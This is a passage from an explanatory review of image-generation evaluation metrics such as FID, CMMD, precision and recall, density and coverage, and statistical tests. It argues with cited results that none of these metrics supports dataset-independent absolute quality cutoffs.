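| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 22.61 | 22.18 |
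| ImageNet | 32 × 32 | 23.04 | 21.79 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 128 × 128 | 25.87 | 12.02 |
| STL-10 | 48 × 48 | 39.56 | 37.06 |

SNGAN would meet an FID cutoff of 15 only on faces. Doubling the width and height of the face images more than doubles its FID.

These figures don't hold image quality constant, so SNGAN may be worse at bedrooms than at faces. SSGAN's results make this plausible, since its FID is lower on bedrooms than on faces at the same image size. A fairer test would change image quality in the same way on each dataset and check whether FID changed similarly.

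Lee and Pak (2026) ran such a test with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*. They generated images to match six datasets and varied the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50. More steps generally produced better images, as measured by ImageReward, a model that predicts which images people prefer. FID should therefore have fallen on every dataset. It fell on two datasets of faces, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, but rose on ImageNet and on two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and Flickr30K. The result for the sixth, MJHQ-30K, was in between.

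If the direction of change depends on the dataset, no rescaling can turn an FID cutoff for faces into one for everyday photographs. Lee and Pak attribute the difference to how tightly a dataset's images cluster in the feature space, which accounts for about 71% of the variation between datasets. FID mostly followed how realistic the generated images were on the tightly clustered faces, but on the more varied datasets it mostly followed how much of the real variety they covered. That coverage can shrink as individual images improve.

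This explanation is tentative because it rests on only six datasets. MJHQ-30K is less tightly clustered than COCO or ImageNet, yet its FID behaved more like that of the face datasets. The clustering measure may do little more than separate faces from everything else. The finding that trends differ between datasets is better supported, because it held when Lee and Pak used another formula or another network.

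Researchers can still use FID to compare models on one dataset. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) reviews the criticisms and concludes that they "do not make FID useless".

### Newer networks

Many researchers blame the Inception network for FID's failures. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that FID depends on how well the generated images match ImageNet's mix of classes, so it can mislead when the images are faces. Stein and colleagues mapped which parts of an image most affected the distance. With Inception features, the important parts of a portrait were typically outside the face, whereas with DINOv2 they usually covered the structure of the whole image.

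DINOv2 features agree with human judges better than Inception features do on most datasets, but they give distances on a different scale. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) measured two ImageNet generators with both networks. The diffusion model DiT-XL/2 had an FID of 1.92 and a DINOv2 distance of 109, while StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, had an FID of 2.09 and a DINOv2 distance of 318. Even on one dataset, two generators with an FID of about 2 can therefore be far apart when measured with another network.

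Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, replaced both the network and the formula. Their metric, CMMD, uses CLIP features and compares pairs of images:

CMMD = 1,000 × [mean k(real, real) + mean k(generated, generated) − 2 × mean k(real, generated)].

The function k measures similarity, equaling 1 for identical features and approaching 0 as they move apart. If the two sets have the same distribution, the three means cancel and CMMD is zero on average. Unlike FID, CMMD doesn't assume that features are normally distributed.

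The researchers tested both metrics on pictures from Muse, a model that generates images from text. Muse builds each picture from a grid of tokens, which are codes for small pieces of the image. They gave each token a 20% chance of being replaced with a random one, which visibly damaged the pictures. They made a second set by stopping Muse before it had finished refining its images.

| Images | FID | CMMD |
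|---|---|---|
| Finished images | 21.40 | 0.721 |
| Finished images with random tokens | 18.02 | 1.190 |
| Images from stopping early | 18.42 | 0.951 |

Lower is better for both metrics, so FID improved when the images got worse. An FID cutoff of 20 would reject the finished images and accept the other two sets. People compared finished images with images from generation stopped early, using 1,633 prompts, and preferred the finished image 92.5% of the time.

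CMMD ranked all three sets correctly, but it doesn't provide a cutoff. In theory it runs from 0 to 2,000, but both the finished and the damaged images scored between 0 and 2. Jayasumana and colleagues used only COCO for real images, so their results don't show whether a CMMD of 1 means the same quality for faces.

### Real photographs as the unit

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* divides a generator's distance from the training set by the distance of real validation photographs:

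FDr = FD(generated, training) / FD(validation, training).

Real validation photographs score exactly 1, but with Inception features that score doesn't work as a quality cutoff. The researchers trained generators to lower FID directly and reached an FID of 0.72, a ratio of 0.43. Yet people still preferred real photographs to images from the strongest generator in the study. When the researchers deliberately trained one model too aggressively on Inception-based metrics, it reached an Inception Score of 660 and an FID of 2.09, but its images had obvious flaws and unnatural colours.

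To reduce the dependence on one network, they average the ratio over six networks. Their best generator at 256 by 256 pixels scores 1.89, but its ratios on the individual networks range from 0.35 to 5.77. On three of the networks, its images are closer to the training set than real validation photographs are. *AdvFD* (2026) also reports an average over only three of the six networks, and the same generator would score 2.69 by that average.

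The ratio also depends on the number of images. Suppose the sample-size bias adds 1.5 to every distance and is the only reason validation photographs don't score zero. A generator with a true distance of 1.5 has a ratio of 3.0/1.5 = 2. With twice as many images in both sets, the bias falls to about 0.75 and the ratio rises to 2.25/0.75 = 3, although the generator hasn't changed. The published ratios are all for ImageNet, so it is also unclear whether a ratio of 2 would mean the same for images of bedrooms.

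*Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) reports each FID beside two reference FIDs computed on real images, one between two batches of the same class and one between healthy and diseased scans. These references help a reader interpret an FID on that dataset, but they have to be recomputed for each new dataset.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure quality and variety separately. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues define them using the same kind of spheres as their realism score. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere around a real photograph. Recall is the share of real photographs that fall inside at least one sphere around a generated image. If a dataset is half cats and half ships, a generator that makes only excellent, varied images of cats should have high precision and a recall of about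 one half.

Both measures run from 0 to 1. Precision, like the realism score, depends on which neighbour sets the radius, so a value of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that 80% of the images are realistic. Vashist and colleagues compared the same 10,000 generated images with 10,000 ImageNet photographs at several settings.

| Neighbour that sets the radius | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.52 | 0.44 |
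| 3rd | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 5th | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 10th | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 50th | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A cutoff of 0.8 on precision would reject the generator at the third neighbour and accept it at the fifth.

Real photographs don't reach a precision of 1 either. Vashist and colleagues measured only 0.51 when they tested real ImageNet photographs against other real ones, using the first neighbour. With 10,000 reference photographs, a new real photograph has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the nearest neighbour of any given one, and so of falling inside its sphere. A new photograph therefore falls inside one sphere on average. Some fall inside several, so many others fall inside none, which keeps precision below 1.

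Generators can also score higher than real photographs on precision. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* reports a precision of 0.75 for real validation photographs and 0.82 for a generator called VAR-d30. Stein and colleagues found that high precision was not consistently associated with a high human error rate.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed density and coverage as replacements for precision and recall. Density counts how many of the spheres around real images contain each generated image, then divides the average count by the number of neighbours used to set the spheres' sizes. By the same counting argument, new real photographs should average 1. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one generated image.

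Density has a better reference point than precision, but it can exceed 1. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) report a density of 2.47 for RESFLOW, a flow model, on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to the oversized spheres around unusual real photographs. In the 2023 human study, people found flow models the least convincing type of generator on CIFAR-10.

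### Tests with known answers

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (*Position*, 2025) tested six measures of quality and six of variety, including precision, recall, density and coverage. They used artificial data instead of images, so they knew what each measure should show. In one test, the real data formed ten clusters and the generated data gradually lost nine of them. In another, the real and generated data differed completely in one dimension but were identical in many others.

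Thirteen of the tests checked whether a measure came close to 0 or 1 when it should. Precision passed two and recall passed four. Density and a variant of recall did best, with eight passes each. All twelve measures failed when the data differed only in fine rounding, and most failed to detect a large difference in one dimension among many.

For a variant of precision called integrated α-precision, 0.5 was about the best possible result in 64 dimensions but indicated bad data in fewer. This matters for cutoffs because the same value can indicate good or bad data depending on the number of dimensions, even when the data are simple bell curves. Räisä and colleagues conclude that "no metric is suitable for absolute evaluations".

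Two of the thirteen tests were designed for tabular data and matter less for images. The researchers did not test FID or the Inception Score. But if a measure misses its limits on simple data, there is little reason to trust its absolute values on photographs, where several of these problems can occur together.

### A score that claims to be a share of good images

Salvy and colleagues designed two metrics, Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage, to address this criticism. A score of 0.4 is supposed to mean that an image set is as good as a mix of 40% real images and 60% bad ones.

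Clipped Density limits the size of the largest spheres and caps each generated image's contribution at 1, so that very typical images can't make up for bad ones. It then divides the result by the score of real images. For Clipped Coverage, the researchers calculated how the score would change as bad images replaced good ones, then corrected the score so that it would fall linearly. When they replaced CIFAR-10 photographs with noise, both metrics fell in proportion to the share of noise.

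If the scores were absolute, they should also be comparable across datasets. Salvy and colleagues scored generated images from the 2023 human study, which allows a rough comparison.

| Dataset | Highest clipped scores, about | Highest human error rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 43.7% |
| FFHQ | 0.4 | 29.9% |
| LSUN bedrooms | 0.7 | 38.7% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 33.0% |

No CIFAR-10 generator in the study scored much above 0.4, so a cutoff of 0.5 would reject all of them, including the best one, which came closest to fooling people. On ImageNet, the clipped scores reached their maximum even though people could still tell whether an image was real about two thirds of the time.

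The two columns measure slightly different things. The clipped scores include coverage, which people can't judge from single images, and the highest values in a row may belong to different generators. Even so, Salvy and colleagues note that the scores seem to vary with the size of the training set, which a measure of the share of good images should not do.

The calibration may be part of the problem because its bad images were pure noise, which falls outside every sphere. Real generators mostly make images with smaller flaws, and how many of those fall inside a sphere depends on how far apart the dataset's photographs are. A score of 0.4 could come from a set that is 60% noise or from one in which every image is slightly wrong, and few people would consider those sets equally good.

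### Distances without spheres, and tests of equality

Vashist and colleagues drop the spheres and use distances directly. Their Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. Because the averages come from individual distances, a researcher can find the images that raise either one.

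Neither distance has a useful reference value for setting a threshold. Fidelity is zero only if every generated image has the same features as a real one, so a generator that copies photographs would get a perfect score. With Inception features, real ImageNet photographs had a fidelity of about 10.6, while images from a one-step generator had 10.5, which is slightly better. Distances also differ between ImageNet classes. They were much smaller for cheeseburgers than for hot-air balloons, so a single cutoff would be stricter for some classes than for others.

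The p-value of a statistical test has the same meaning on every dataset. Chen's metric, ZID, combines six measures of how two sets of images differ. The test first computes the score for the real and generated images. It then mixes the images, divides them at random into two sets and computes the score again, repeating this hundreds of times. The p-value is roughly the share of random divisions that score at least as high as the original one. For the noise images that had scored better than real photographs on FID, none of 499 random divisions scored that high, compared with about a third for real photographs.

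On any dataset, a small p-value means the test has detected a difference, but it doesn't show how large the difference is or whether it matters to anyone looking at the images. *M3-Score* (2026), which evaluates generated medical scans, notes that a significant result "indicates a detectable difference rather than a level of quality". Its p-values did not distinguish between the generators, although the best generator covered 38% of the variety in the real scans and another covered only 0.2%.

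The result also depends on how many images the test uses. A poor generator can pass with a small sample, while with enough images even a tiny difference from real photographs becomes statistically significant. The ZID score has the same limitation, and Chen compares scores only when the sample size, network, real images and processing are the same.
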